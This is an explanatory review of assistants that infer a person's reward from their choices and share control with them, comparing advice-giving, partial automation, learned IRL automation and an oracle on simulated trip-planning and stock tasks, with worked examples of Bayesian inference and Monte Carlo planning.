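# Assistants that infer a person's reward and share control: how they compare with unassisted people, learned automation and an oracle

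## What does it mean to share control with an assistant that infers what you want?

In shared control, a person and a machine both make decisions in the same task. Roboticists, many of whom now call it "shared autonomy", use it to steer robotic arms and computer cursors. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, extend the idea to software that observes a person and then acts on their behalf, such as recommendation engines, adaptive interfaces and intelligent assistants. Good help depends on what the person wants, but in many tasks nobody can specify that in a form the machine can use. An assistant can instead infer it from the person's choices during the task. The natural alternatives are the person working alone and an automaton that first learns what the person wants and then does everything itself.

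In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) simulated planning a day trip from 100 sights, each with a location, a visiting time, an admission price and some of 20 topics. The whole trip, including walking, should fit into 12 hours. A person can tell a good plan from a dull one, but would struggle to write down a formula that weighs an hour looking at old ships against the ticket price. The assistant therefore has to infer what the person wants from the sights they add and drop.

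The person can choose sights by their own tastes, but there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible selections, most of them far too long for a day, and people judge by eye how much walking one more sight will add. The assistant can search quickly and compute the route exactly, but it starts without information about the person's tastes.

### The trip as a decision process

Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in sequence. The *state* is the current situation, here the set of sights on the plan so far. An *action* is a move open to the decision-maker, here adding a sight or dropping one. Once the plan runs past 12 hours, dropping is the only move left. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the trip task,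 each action has only one possible result, so adding the aquarium always produces a plan with the aquarium in it. In De Peuter and Kaski's other task, deciding how much of three products to make each day, demand is random, so the same decision can leave the shelves full or empty.

The *reward function* scores each step by how good it is for the person. In the day trip, the reward is the change in the plan's value, and that value is an enjoyment score multiplied by a price score. The enjoyment score is the total minutes spent at the sights, with each sight's minutes weighted by the share of its topics that interest the person. The price score stays near 1 for a cheap trip and falls towards 0 as total admission passes what the person is willing to pay. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every state.

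A policy needs a score for the whole episode, and the standard one is discounted cumulative reward, also called the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. When outcomes depend on chance, the aim is the highest average return.

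Suppose the person adds a 90-minute museum whose topics all interest them, then a 60-minute garden where half of the topics do, then a 40-minute gallery that suits them completely. Tickets are cheap, so the price score stays at 1. Counted in enjoyed minutes, the rewards are 90, 30 and 40. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is

$$90 + 0.9 \times 30 + 0.81 \times 40 = 90 + 27 + 32.4 = 149.4$$

If the gallery had come first and the museum last, the finished plan would have been the same, but the return would have dropped to 40 + 27 + 72.9 = 139.9. With $\gamma = 1$, both orders score 160, the value of the finished plan. Discounting favours finding the good sights early. The order matters little for a plan on paper, and De Peuter and Kaski leave the discount out when they score trips. They apply it to the stock of products, where every day brings real sales and costs.

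### Reading tastes from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and its central difficulty: many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A person who adds the maritime museum to the plan may like ships, history or free entry, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. Later Bayesian methods assign probabilities to all the candidates and update them as the person makes more choices, so adding a second ship museum makes it more probable that the person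 likes ships.

The candidate rewards come from a formula that the designer, rather than the person, has to write. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used driving as their example of a task where people struggle to specify how to weigh one aim against another. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only the weights to find. The day-trip assistant is similarly given a formula for how topics and prices combine. It lacks the *reward parameters*, meaning which of the 20 topics appeal to this person and how much they will pay.

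IRL also needs a *human model*, a formula for how likely the person is to take each action given their reward function. A model in which people always pick the best action would break at the first slip, since a single odd choice would rule out the true tastes for good. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

$Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, including what it makes possible later, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If a person is choosing between a castle worth 50 minutes of enjoyment and a market worth 30, and $\beta$ is 0.1 per minute, they are $e^{0.1 \times 20} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to choose the castle as the market. The probability that they choose the castle is therefore 7.4/8.4,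 or about 88%. If the gap were 5 minutes instead of 20, it would be about 62%. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to choose either, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that they choose the castle approaches 100%.

The assistant can also use these numbers to infer what the person wants from what they do. Suppose it is unsure whether the person is this castle-lover or a market-lover with the two values swapped. Seeing the person add the castle multiplies the odds in favour of the castle-lover by 7.4.

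Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, derive a version of the rule that gives extra weight to the options a person leans towards by default. They assume that people trade the value of a choice against the mental effort of departing from that default. The rule still models slips, which go in all directions, so it doesn't capture habits, which push a person's choices the same way every time. For example, about half of De Peuter and Kaski's simulated planners never consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If an assistant didn't account for this, it would infer from a skipped aquarium across town that the planner dislikes aquariums. De Peuter and Kaski therefore add *bias parameters* to the human model. These are unknown numbers that describe such habits, and the assistant infers them together with the person's tastes.

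### Who decides, and who knows the reward

The ways of dividing the work between a person and a machine range from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything.

| Condition | Who changes the plan | What the machine knows of the person's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person | No machine takes part |
| Advice only | The person, after seeing a suggestion | Begins with a rough prior; infers more from each choice |
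| Advice with automation | The person or the assistant, which either suggests a change or makes one | The same |
| Partial automation | The assistant by default; the person when the assistant hands back a step | Begins with a rough prior; infers more from the steps it hands back |
| IRL automation | The person for a set number of steps, then the automaton for all the rest | Infers from the opening steps, then learns nothing more |
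| Oracle automation | The automaton | Has the true reward function from the start |

Under advice only, which De Peuter and Kaski call AI-advised decision-making (AIAD), the assistant suggests adding the aquarium to the plan. The person can ignore the suggestion, and if they recognize that it is bad, they lose only a moment's attention. Under advice with automation, the assistant can add the aquarium itself, and the person has no chance to stop it first. Under partial automation, the assistant gives no advice, and when it is too unsure to act, the person takes that step unaided. Under IRL automation, the assistant might watch the person make ten additions, then clear the plan and build its own.

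Nobody planning a real trip could use the oracle, because it needs a formula for their tastes that they cannot write. In a simulation, the experimenters make up the tastes, so they can give the oracle the formula. The oracle's score then estimates the best that anyone could achieve.

The machine's control increases steadily from the unassisted person to the oracle, but the decision-maker's knowledge of the reward does not. The simulated planner that stands in for the unassisted person acts on its own preferences, and the oracle is given those preferences, so both know what the person wants. The difference between their scores therefore comes from the quality of the planning, and it is how much room an assistant has to improve on the unassisted score. In the conditions between these two, the machine plans better than the person but knows less about the person's preferences, and each condition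 tries a different way of combining their strengths.

Papers draw the line between assistance and automation in different places. De Peuter and Kaski class shared autonomy in robotics as automation because the robot uses a person's commands as clues and need not obey them. In a table of earlier work, Zhu and colleagues list a 2018 version of shared autonomy among the methods that leave the human in control. Kaski co-wrote both papers, so the difference seems to reflect loose terminology more than a dispute between research groups. The ladder avoids this problem by classifying methods more narrowly, according to who takes the action that changes the state.

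### Where the idea came from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that observes a person pursuing a goal and chooses helpful actions without seeing the goal. A longer 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues, under the same title, models this as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person and assistant take turns, the assistant may pass, and all rewards are defined from the person's point of view. The goal comes from a finite list, such as the dishes a cook might make or the folders a computer user might open. For the day trip, such a list would be very long, since 20 topics that each either appeal or do not make 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million, possible sets of tastes, even before considering price. The 2014 paper's *oracle assistant* knows the goal but still works alongside the person, whereas oracle automation does the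 whole job.

Robotics came to the same problem through the joystick. A person steering an arm towards one of several objects gives commands all the time, so the system can mix the two inputs instead of taking turns. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula:

$$u_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

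At $\alpha = 0$ the person has full control, and at $\alpha = 1$ the machine does. Many systems guessed the person's most likely goal and raised $\alpha$ as confidence in the guess grew. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, objected that on a cluttered table there may be no single most likely goal. Their robot evaluates each movement by how useful it would be under every possible goal, so if both candidate objects lie ahead, it moves its arm forward before it has identified which one the person wants. A day trip either includes an aquarium or doesn't, so an assistant that helps plan one can't blend its choice with the person's. It can still weigh all the possible goals, for example by suggesting a museum that has both ships and paintings while it is unsure which the person prefers.

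These models treat the person as something to predict. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the human and the robot as two players in what is now called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward parameters at the start, so the human has a reason to teach the robot. Someone planning a trip who knows that the assistant is learning might begin with the sight that best shows their tastes, even if another would improve the plan more. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which the assistant sees the reward for the actions the two players took but never learns what other actions would have earned.

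De Peuter and Kaski (AAAI 2023) studied how to assist a person whose problem is new and whose habits are unknown. They write that earlier work assumed everything about the person's behaviour except the reward to be known in advance. This slightly overstates the case, since Fern and colleagues, in a 2006 version of their paper, started from a softmax guess about the person and corrected it from observation. But they made those corrections at the end of each episode, and an assistant helping to plan a single day out has no earlier episode to learn from. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant must infer tastes and habits within the one trip it is helping to plan, which is why their title includes "zero-shot". They also compared the methods on the same simulated planner, with the same tastes and the same 100 sights, as it worked alone, took advice, and was replaced by an automated system.

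## How does the assistant infer the reward and choose its next step?

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant repeatedly recommends an action, observes what the person does, revises its estimate of their tastes and habits, and plans the next recommendation. It relies on a model of the person both to interpret their last choice and to predict how they will respond to the next recommendation.

### What the assistant starts with

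The designer gives the assistant the task's states, actions, transition function, discount factor and starting state, along with a family of reward functions $R_\omega$, where $\omega$ is the hidden reward parameters. For the day trip, the assistant's prior gives each topic a 0.3 chance of appealing to the person, and the spending limit is usually enough for about 14 average tickets. In the stock task, $\omega$ contains the profit on each product, the cost of storing an unsold item, and the cost of turning a customer away when a product runs out.

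The bias parameters, written $\theta$, are hidden too. Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, had already described decision problems in which both the dynamics and the rewards depend on numbers the decision-maker can't observe, such as the mass of an object it has to lift. De Peuter and Kaski treat advising as a problem of this kind in which the hidden numbers describe a person.

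In this problem, the assistant's actions are pieces of advice, and a piece of advice leaves the plan as it is until the person does something. If the assistant advises action $a'$ in state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

$$\mathcal{T}_{\omega,\theta}(s' \mid s, a') = \sum_{a} \hat\pi(a \mid s, a'; \theta, \omega)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the human model, which gives the probability that the person takes action $a$ after hearing the advice. $T$ is the task's transition function, and the sum runs over all the actions the person might take. Suppose the assistant recommends the aquarium, and the human model predicts that this person will add it with probability 0.7, add the castle instead with probability 0.2, and drop a sight with probability 0.1. The three possible next plans then have those probabilities. In the stock task, the next state also depends on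 random demand.

When the assistant acts directly, as it can under advice with automation, the person's reaction drops out of the formula:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\omega,\theta}(s' \mid s, a') = T(s' \mid s, a')$$

This makes the assistant's own edits predictable but uninformative. When the assistant adds the aquarium, the plan includes the aquarium whatever the person's reward is, so the result is equally likely under every hypothesis and the assistant's beliefs don't change. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) apply the same principle to a robot arm, inferring a person's goal only from their joystick commands. If the arm's own movements counted as evidence, the robot could move towards a likely object, treat that movement as a sign that the person wants the object, and become more confident without any new input.

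### How the human model treats advice

De Peuter and Kaski assume that people settle for a suggestion only if they can't find a better action themselves. Their simulated person therefore makes two choices in a row. The person first picks an action of their own by the softmax rule:

$$p_1(a) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{\beta_1 \hat Q(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\, e^{\beta_1 \hat Q(b)}}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the extra weight for actions the person leans towards by default, $\hat Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ as the person sees it, and $\beta_1$ takes the place of $\beta$. The person then compares their own choice $a$ with the advised action $a'$, and switches with probability

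$$p(a \to a') = \frac{e^{\beta_2 (\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a))}}{1 + e^{\beta_2 (\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a))}}$$

If the two actions look equally good, the person switches half the time. If $\beta_2$ is 10, the probability of switching is $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or about 88%, when the advised action is better by 0.2, and about 12% when it is worse by 0.2. With $\beta_2 = 1$, the probabilities would be 55% and 45%, and the person would hardly distinguish good advice from bad. In the day trip, De Peuter and Kaski set $\beta_2$ to ten times $\beta_1$, because judging one suggestion is easier than finding the best of a hundred sights.

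The person can end up taking the advised action in two ways: they choose it themselves, or they choose something else and switch. The total probability is

$$\hat\pi(a' \mid a') = p_1(a') + \sum_{a \neq a'} p_1(a)\, p(a \to a')$$

For any other action $a$, the probability is $p_1(a)\,(1 - p(a \to a'))$, because the person must first choose $a$ and then decline to switch to $a'$. In design tasks such as the trip, they finally compare the action they settled on with doing nothing.

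Under this model, bad advice does little damage when $\beta_2$ is high, since the person nearly always turns it down. This assumption about people gives advice an advantage over automation before any experiment begins. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that the safety of advice depends on this assumption. They add that the assistant can allow for a habit that leads people to follow bad advice, provided the designer has included that habit in the human model.

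### Where the habits enter

$\hat Q$ has a hat because the person may see the task differently from how it really is. The assistant computes $\hat Q$ by searching ahead in the person's version of the task, three steps for the trip and two for the stock. Most of the biases affect $\hat Q$ through this version.

For the trip, the person's version of the task differs from the real one in two ways. First, the simulated planner estimates by eye how much a new sight would lengthen the walk, using a rule of thumb that psychologists have observed in people solving routing puzzles. Every simulated planner does this, so the assistant doesn't need to infer it. Second, a planner may ignore sights more than 500 metres from the route, which De Peuter and Kaski call an *anchoring bias*. Planners with this bias can't add such a sight in their version of the task, so they refuse it even when the assistant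 recommends it. A yes or no in $\theta$ records whether the planner has this bias.

In the stock task, the bias is a matter of degree. The demand for a product on a given day has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The simulated manager can't plan with a whole distribution, so they replace it with a single number:

$$\hat d = \mu + \theta \sigma$$

If mean demand is 2 units and the standard deviation is 1, an optimist with $\theta = 1$ prepares to sell 3 units and a pessimist with $\theta = -1$ prepares to sell 1. The optimist produces too much and pays for storage, while the pessimist runs out and loses customers.

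Habits can look like preferences in this task too. A manager who overproduces may be an optimist or may think that losing a customer is very costly. As De Peuter and Kaski note, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that observations can't always separate biases from rewards. The assistant has a better chance because the designer has already reduced each bias to one unknown number and the assistant can use further choices to distinguish the explanations. If a planner who skipped a distant aquarium eagerly adds a smaller one next to the route, anchoring becomes the more likely explanation.

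### What one response reveals

Suppose the assistant is learning from a single choice and has two equally likely hypotheses about the person. A garden-lover values adding a sculpture garden at 1 and adding a ship museum at 0, and for a museum-lover the reverse is true. There are no other options, default leanings or habits. Here $\beta_1$ is 1 and $\beta_2$ is 10.

| Who the person is | Probability of adding the garden without advice | Probability of adding the garden when the assistant recommends it |
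|---|---|---|
| Garden-lover | 0.731 | 0.99999 |
| Museum-lover | 0.269 | 0.269 |

Without advice, a garden-lover adds the garden with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the person adds the garden without advice, the probability that they are a garden-lover rises from 0.5 to 0.731.

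Now suppose that the assistant recommends the garden first. A garden-lover almost always ends up with it, because even after slipping and choosing the museum they switch when they hear the advice. If the person adds the garden, the probability that they are a garden-lover is

$$\frac{0.99999}{0.99999 + 0.269} \approx 0.79$$

This is only a little better than 0.73, because a museum-lover would add the garden by mistake 27% of the time, and the advice gives them no reason to reconsider. A refusal is much stronger evidence. To end up with the museum, a garden-lover would have to choose it by mistake and then turn down the garden, which happens about once in 82,000 times. A museum-lover refuses 73% of the time, so after a refusal the odds are about 60,000 to 1 that the person is a museum-lover.

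The assistant can therefore use advice to learn about the person as well as to guide them. Its best guess about the person is right 73% of the time if it only watches one choice, and 87% of the time if it recommends the garden first.

This gain disappears if the person doesn't judge advice on its merits. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) uses a simpler human model, in which the person accepts a suggestion with some probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows their own policy. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 for every suggestion, accepting raises the probability of "garden-lover" only to 0.58, and refusing raises the probability of "museum-lover" only to 0.73. The best guess is right 62% of the time, which is worse than if the assistant had made no suggestion, because half of the time the person simply does what was suggested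 and reveals nothing about their preferences. The assistant also performed worse when it misjudged $\alpha$, most of all when it greatly overestimated how often the person would accept.

Refusals are also informative in Zhu and colleagues' model, in which people find large changes hard to judge. A person weighs the gain from a proposed change against a penalty that grows with the change's distance from the current design, and the assistant has to learn how steep that penalty is. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the penalty eventually outgrows the gain, the most informative proposal is one the person will probably refuse. In one of their examples, the person is equally likely to accept or refuse a proposal at distance 2, but the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the chance of acceptance is about 17%. The assistant learns little from very short distances, where the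 penalty hardly affects the answer, or from very long ones, where the person is certain to refuse.

### Keeping track of a million possible people

De Peuter and Kaski use a *particle filter*, which replaces the full set of hypotheses with a weighted sample, because updating the probability of every possible set of tastes and habits after every choice would take too long. Each of the 1,024 particles is a hypothetical person with 20 topic preferences, a spending limit and either an anchoring bias or none. After each choice, the assistant multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that this hypothetical person would have made the same choice after the same advice. It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The stock task uses 2,048 particles.

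De Peuter and Kaski draw the particles once and never replace them, so the assistant can only choose among the hypothetical people it started with. Under their prior, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 1,024 particles matches the real person on all 20 topics. As evidence comes in, the weight gathers on the particles that fit best, even if all of them are wrong. They see signs of this late in the trips, when the assistant's uncertainty is low but its error is still high. The assistant had much less trouble with the anchoring bias, which has only two possible values, and identified it with 95% accuracy after two interactions.

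The same approach can handle habits that change during the task. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on faulty memories, such as someone who looks for their phone in the wrong rooms because they have forgotten where they last used it. An assistant watching this person has to estimate how quickly they forget, which is fixed, and what they currently remember, which changes. It uses one set of particles for the rate of forgetting, and attaches to each particle a second set for the possible contents of memory. In simulations of a maze task, the assistant recovered the person's memory limit from fewer than 100 observed steps.

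### Choosing advice by simulation

To choose its next suggestion, the assistant needs to compare what would happen after each possible one. The person's response depends on who they are, and it changes what the assistant believes. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) presented a planning method for a similar problem, in which the reward function is known but the transition function isn't. De Peuter and Kaski extended it to unknown rewards and called the result Generalized Hidden Parameter Monte Carlo Planning (GHPMCP).

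The method builds a tree of possible futures by running a large number of short simulations. Each one goes as follows:

1. Draw one hypothetical person from the current beliefs.
2. Choose a piece of advice $a'$ to try on them, namely the one with the highest value of $Q(a') + c\sqrt{\log N / N(a')}$. Here $Q(a')$ is the average score of that advice so far, $N(a')$ is how often the search has tried it at this point in the tree, and $N$ is the number of visits to this point.
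3. Use the human model to draw this person's response, and the task's transition function to draw the next state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same person until the simulation reaches a point that is new to the tree or hits the depth limit.
5. Add up the rewards according to this person's reward function, and update the averages along the path.

The square root in step 2 is larger for advice the search has rarely tried, so the search occasionally returns to such advice instead of settling on whatever scored well early. After 750,000 simulations for the trip, or 500,000 for the stock, the assistant gives the advice with the highest average score.

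The assistant never has to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree. If 1,000 simulations of the garden and museum example begin by recommending the garden, about 500 of them contain a garden-lover, and practically all of these accept. Of the 500 museum-lovers, about 134 add the garden by mistake. So 634 simulations reach the point in the tree where the person has added the garden, and 500 of them, or 79%, contain a garden-lover, which matches the figure from Bayes' rule. The other 366 reach the point where the person has refused, and practically all of them contain a museum-lover. Because the people at each point in the tree are in the right proportions, averaging their scores there gives the right answer.

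A lemma in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) justifies this shortcut. It requires the search to choose actions without using knowledge of which hypothetical person it has drawn. For the same reason, GHPMCP uses the simulated rewards to score the advice but leaves them out of the history that identifies a place in the tree. The real assistant will see the person's actions but not their rewards, so its later advice can't depend on those rewards. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) explains that, with the shortcut, $K$ simulations of $T$ steps need only $K$ draws and one belief update, instead of about $TK$ draws and an update at every step.

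Guez and colleagues proved that, with enough simulations, their search comes as close as desired to the best plan possible with the same beliefs. On a standard maze problem, it earned an average total reward of 965, against 818 for the best of six earlier methods. The proof requires the search to continue until discounting makes later rewards negligible. De Peuter and Kaski stop after two pieces of advice on the trip and four on the stock, and count any later reward as zero. On the trip, the search therefore counts what the response to a suggestion will contribute to the next piece of advice, but not to any advice after that.

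Even a search this short can account for the value of information. Suppose that after the choice between the garden and the museum, the assistant will add one more sight itself. One candidate is worth 1 to a garden-lover and 0 to a museum-lover, and the other is the reverse. If the assistant recommends the garden and sees the response, it will pick the right sight 87% of the time, so this second step is worth 0.87 on average. If it adds the garden itself, it learns nothing, and the second step is worth 0.5 on average. The tree has separate branches for acceptance and refusal, so the search can choose the best sight for each and count the difference of 0.37 in favour of giving advice.

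Zhu and colleagues used a two-step task to test how much it matters that the planner updates its beliefs within the search. Their assistant could propose one of two final designs immediately, or first propose an intermediate step towards one of them. A simulated person valued their preferred design at 5 and the other at 4, so they would be inclined to accept either, and their answer would reveal little. They valued an intermediate step at 1 if it led towards the preferred design and at −3 if it led towards the other. A planner that updated its beliefs within the search began with an intermediate step in all 200 episodes, and the person ended up with their preferred design in 81.5% of them. A planner that looked just as far ahead without updating its beliefs never began with an intermediate step and succeeded in only 55.5% of episodes. The gain in value was much smaller, 4.73 against 4.54,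 because the person valued the two designs almost equally. Zhu and colleagues designed the task so that proposing an intermediate step first would help, so the results confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how much it would add in an ordinary task.

De Peuter and Kaski considered several other planners. The one Perez and colleagues used with hidden-parameter problems ignores how informative an action is. *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothetical person from the assistant's current beliefs and chooses the best action for them, which makes the advice erratic while the assistant is still uncertain. Fern and colleagues' method for the hidden-goal problem samples a few outcomes of every available action, which De Peuter and Kaski judged would become impractical with so many possible suggestions.

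### What the search costs

To simulate each response, the assistant has to run a separate search to compute how one hypothetical person would value the available actions. De Peuter and Kaski saved time by storing these results for reuse and by planning with a sample of 100 particles for the trip and 200 for the stock, but the computation was still heavy.

| Method | Processor time per day-trip run | Processor time per stock run |
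|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 10 h 10 min | 3 h 12 min |
| Advice with automation | 13 h 46 min | 6 h 36 min |
| Partial automation | 3 h 19 min | 43 min |
| IRL automation: inferring the reward | 6 h 47 min | 27 min |
| IRL automation: planning afterwards | 37 min | 43 min |
| Oracle automation | 1 h 17 min | 29 min |

A day-trip run covers up to 30 interactions, and advice takes about 20 minutes of processor time per suggestion. Few people would wait that long for a suggestion, though several processors can share the work. The oracle needs much less computation because it has no person to predict. Later systems reduce the wait by doing more of the work in advance, such as AssistanceZero, a 2025 planner that uses deep reinforcement learning.

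### A faster method that never asks

A robot arm has to respond to the joystick many times a second, which rules out a search of this kind. Javdani and colleagues use *hindsight optimisation*, also known as QMDP, which avoids most of the computation with one simplifying assumption: that all uncertainty about the person's goal will vanish at the next step. The robot then scores each possible movement $a$ by

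$$Q^{HS}(b, u, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the arm, $u$ is the person's joystick command, and $b(g)$ is the current probability that the person's goal is $g$. $Q_g$ is the total penalty, such as time taken, for making this movement and then finishing the task in the best way for goal $g$. The robot picks the movement with the lowest score. Javdani and colleagues also assume in their experiments that the person will stop steering and leave the rest to the robot, which lets them compute $Q_g$ with a simple formula. Their system updates 50 times a second.

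The score is always optimistic, because the robot won't really know the goal at the next step. This optimism also removes any reason to gather information. In the example with the extra sight, hindsight optimisation would value the second step at 1 whether the assistant had recommended the garden or added it without asking, because it assumes the assistant will know the person's tastes by then. The 0.37 advantage of giving advice therefore disappears. The robot still learns from whatever the person does, but it never chooses a movement in order to learn.

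Javdani and colleagues argue that this suits a joystick because the person is always steering, which gives the robot evidence about the goal without it having to look for any. The robot only needs to tell two goals apart when they call for different movements, and then the person's steering will usually show which one they want. To gather information on purpose, the robot would have to move the arm to a place where people with different goals would steer in very different directions. That could mean moving away from the cup the person is reaching for, and earlier research suggests that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. The argument is weaker for a trip planner, which gets one response per suggestion and can learn far more from some suggestions than from others.

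Both methods assume that what the person wants stays the same. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) finds that Javdani and colleagues' robot can lag without limit behind a person who changes their goal, because it accumulates evidence for the old one. In the garden example, each unprompted choice of a museum multiplies the odds in favour of "museum-lover" by about 2.7. After ten such choices the odds are roughly 22,000 to 1, and the person would have to choose ten gardens in a row to bring them back to even. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant updates its beliefs in the same way, so it would be just as slow to notice that someone's tastes had changed halfway through planning the day.

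## What do the baselines do, and how are they scored?

De Peuter and Kaski built their baselines from the same parts as their assistant: the simulated person, the particle filter and a tree search. Each baseline leaves out or replaces one or two of these parts, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in score.

### The person alone

De Peuter and Kaski model the unassisted person by setting the human model's probability of switching to a recommended action to zero, so the person always keeps their own first choice. The person's tastes, habits and consistency stay the same.

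How much an assistant can improve on this baseline depends on how badly the simulated person plans, which the experimenters controlled. For the day trip, they tuned the range of $\beta_1$ until the planners were good enough to benefit from help but not so good that they didn't need it. This is a sensible way to test assistance, but it makes the size of the improvement weak evidence of how much real trip planners would gain. The ranking of the methods is more informative because they all help the same simulated planner.

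### Watch first, then automate

IRL automation watches the person for $N$ steps and then takes over. It uses the same form of human model as the advising assistant and also has to infer the unknown numbers in it. It then plans for the *expected reward*, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to "only likes ships" and 0.4 to "only likes gardens", it values an hour at a ship museum at 36 enjoyed minutes and an hour in a garden at 24. It will choose the ship museum every time because it has stopped learning.

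In the trip task, the automaton clears the plan and starts again after watching the person, so the observed steps take up the person's effort but don't affect the quality of the final plan. In the stock task, the shop can't go back to its first day, so the automaton takes over whatever inventory the person has left, and the first $N$ days earn only what the person could earn unaided.

De Peuter and Kaski tried switching after 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 interactions in the trip task, and after 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 days in the stock task. For the stock task, they report the best full-episode score of the five, which came from switching after 10 days. Choosing the switch point after seeing the results favours the baseline, since a real shop owner would have to choose it in advance.

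With $N = 0$, the automaton acts on the prior alone. On the trip, the prior makes every topic equally likely to appeal to the person, so every sight with at least one topic has the same expected interest, 0.3. The automaton can only look for long visits, cheap tickets and short walks.

In the stock task, the prior is much more useful. The cost of storing an item for a day averages about 0.24, the cost of turning a customer away averages 0.5, and the most profitable product always earns 1 per item. The automaton also has the demand distributions, so it can run the shop reasonably well for an average owner before learning anything about this one.

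### Ask first, then automate

*Preference learning* uses questions instead of observation. Before the automaton starts planning, the person picks the better trip in each of $N$ pairs of complete day trips. The simulated person chooses by applying the softmax rule to the values of the two trips.

The system picks the questions with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the largest average reduction in uncertainty. In the earlier example of the garden-lover and the museum-lover, the system starts with one bit of uncertainty. An answer as reliable as the person's unprompted choice reduces this to 0.84 bits, a gain of 0.16 bits. Asking someone to choose between two trips that both people value equally would gain nothing.

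The answers are more reliable evidence than observed choices. The simulated person compares trips by their true value, so the misjudged walks and the refusal to consider distant sights don't distort the answers. De Peuter and Kaski left this baseline out of the stock task, where the owner would have to answer all the questions before the first day of business.

### Automate, but hand back some steps

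De Peuter and Kaski included partial automation to represent earlier assistance-game methods, such as the one by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and rebuilt it to infer the person's habits too. A search determines when to hand a step back to the person. The main difference from advice with automation is that the person gets no suggestion on their turn.

Partial automation handed back some steps on the trip but none in the stock task, so in the stock task it had no more information about the owner than IRL automation with $N = 0$. The two differed there only in how many simulations their search ran per decision, which was 500,000 for partial automation and a million for IRL automation. The stock results therefore can't show whether handing back steps is a good idea.

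### Oracle automation, oracle assistants and full autonomy

Oracle automation uses the same kind of planner as IRL automation. In theory, no way of sharing control can beat a perfect version of it, because a person and an assistant together produce some policy for the task, and no policy has a higher expected return than the optimal one. This holds even if the pair's decisions depend on the whole history of their interaction, since in a Markov decision process memory can't improve on the best policy that depends only on the current state.

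Dieckow and Murena state this bound together with a lower one:

$$V^*(s) \geq V^{\text{assisted}}(s) \geq V^{\text{alone}}(s)$$

The three $V$ terms are the expected returns from state $s$ under the optimal policy, for the person with an assistant, and for the person alone. The upper bound holds for any assistant, but the lower bound requires one that knows exactly how the person behaves and plans perfectly around it. Such an assistant can't lower the person's expected return, because it can always suggest what the person would have done anyway.

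The oracle's score is an upper bound only on average, so a method can beat it in a single run if demand happens to suit the method's choices. The bound also assumes that the machine can take every action the person can. If only the person could phone a supplier, for example, the person and machine together could do better than any machine alone.

A measured oracle is also an imperfect planner. In the stock task, the manager can make any multiple of two of each product, up to 12 items in total, which gives 84 possible production plans a day. Four days of plans make about 50 million sequences, even before random demand is included, but the oracle runs only a million simulations. It also counts everything after the fourth day as worth zero. Demand sometimes exceeds the daily capacity of 12, so a good manager has to build up stock in advance, but the oracle can't prepare for a busy day beyond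 those four days. De Peuter and Kaski call the oracle an upper bound, but this one only estimates that bound, so an advised person could in principle score higher.

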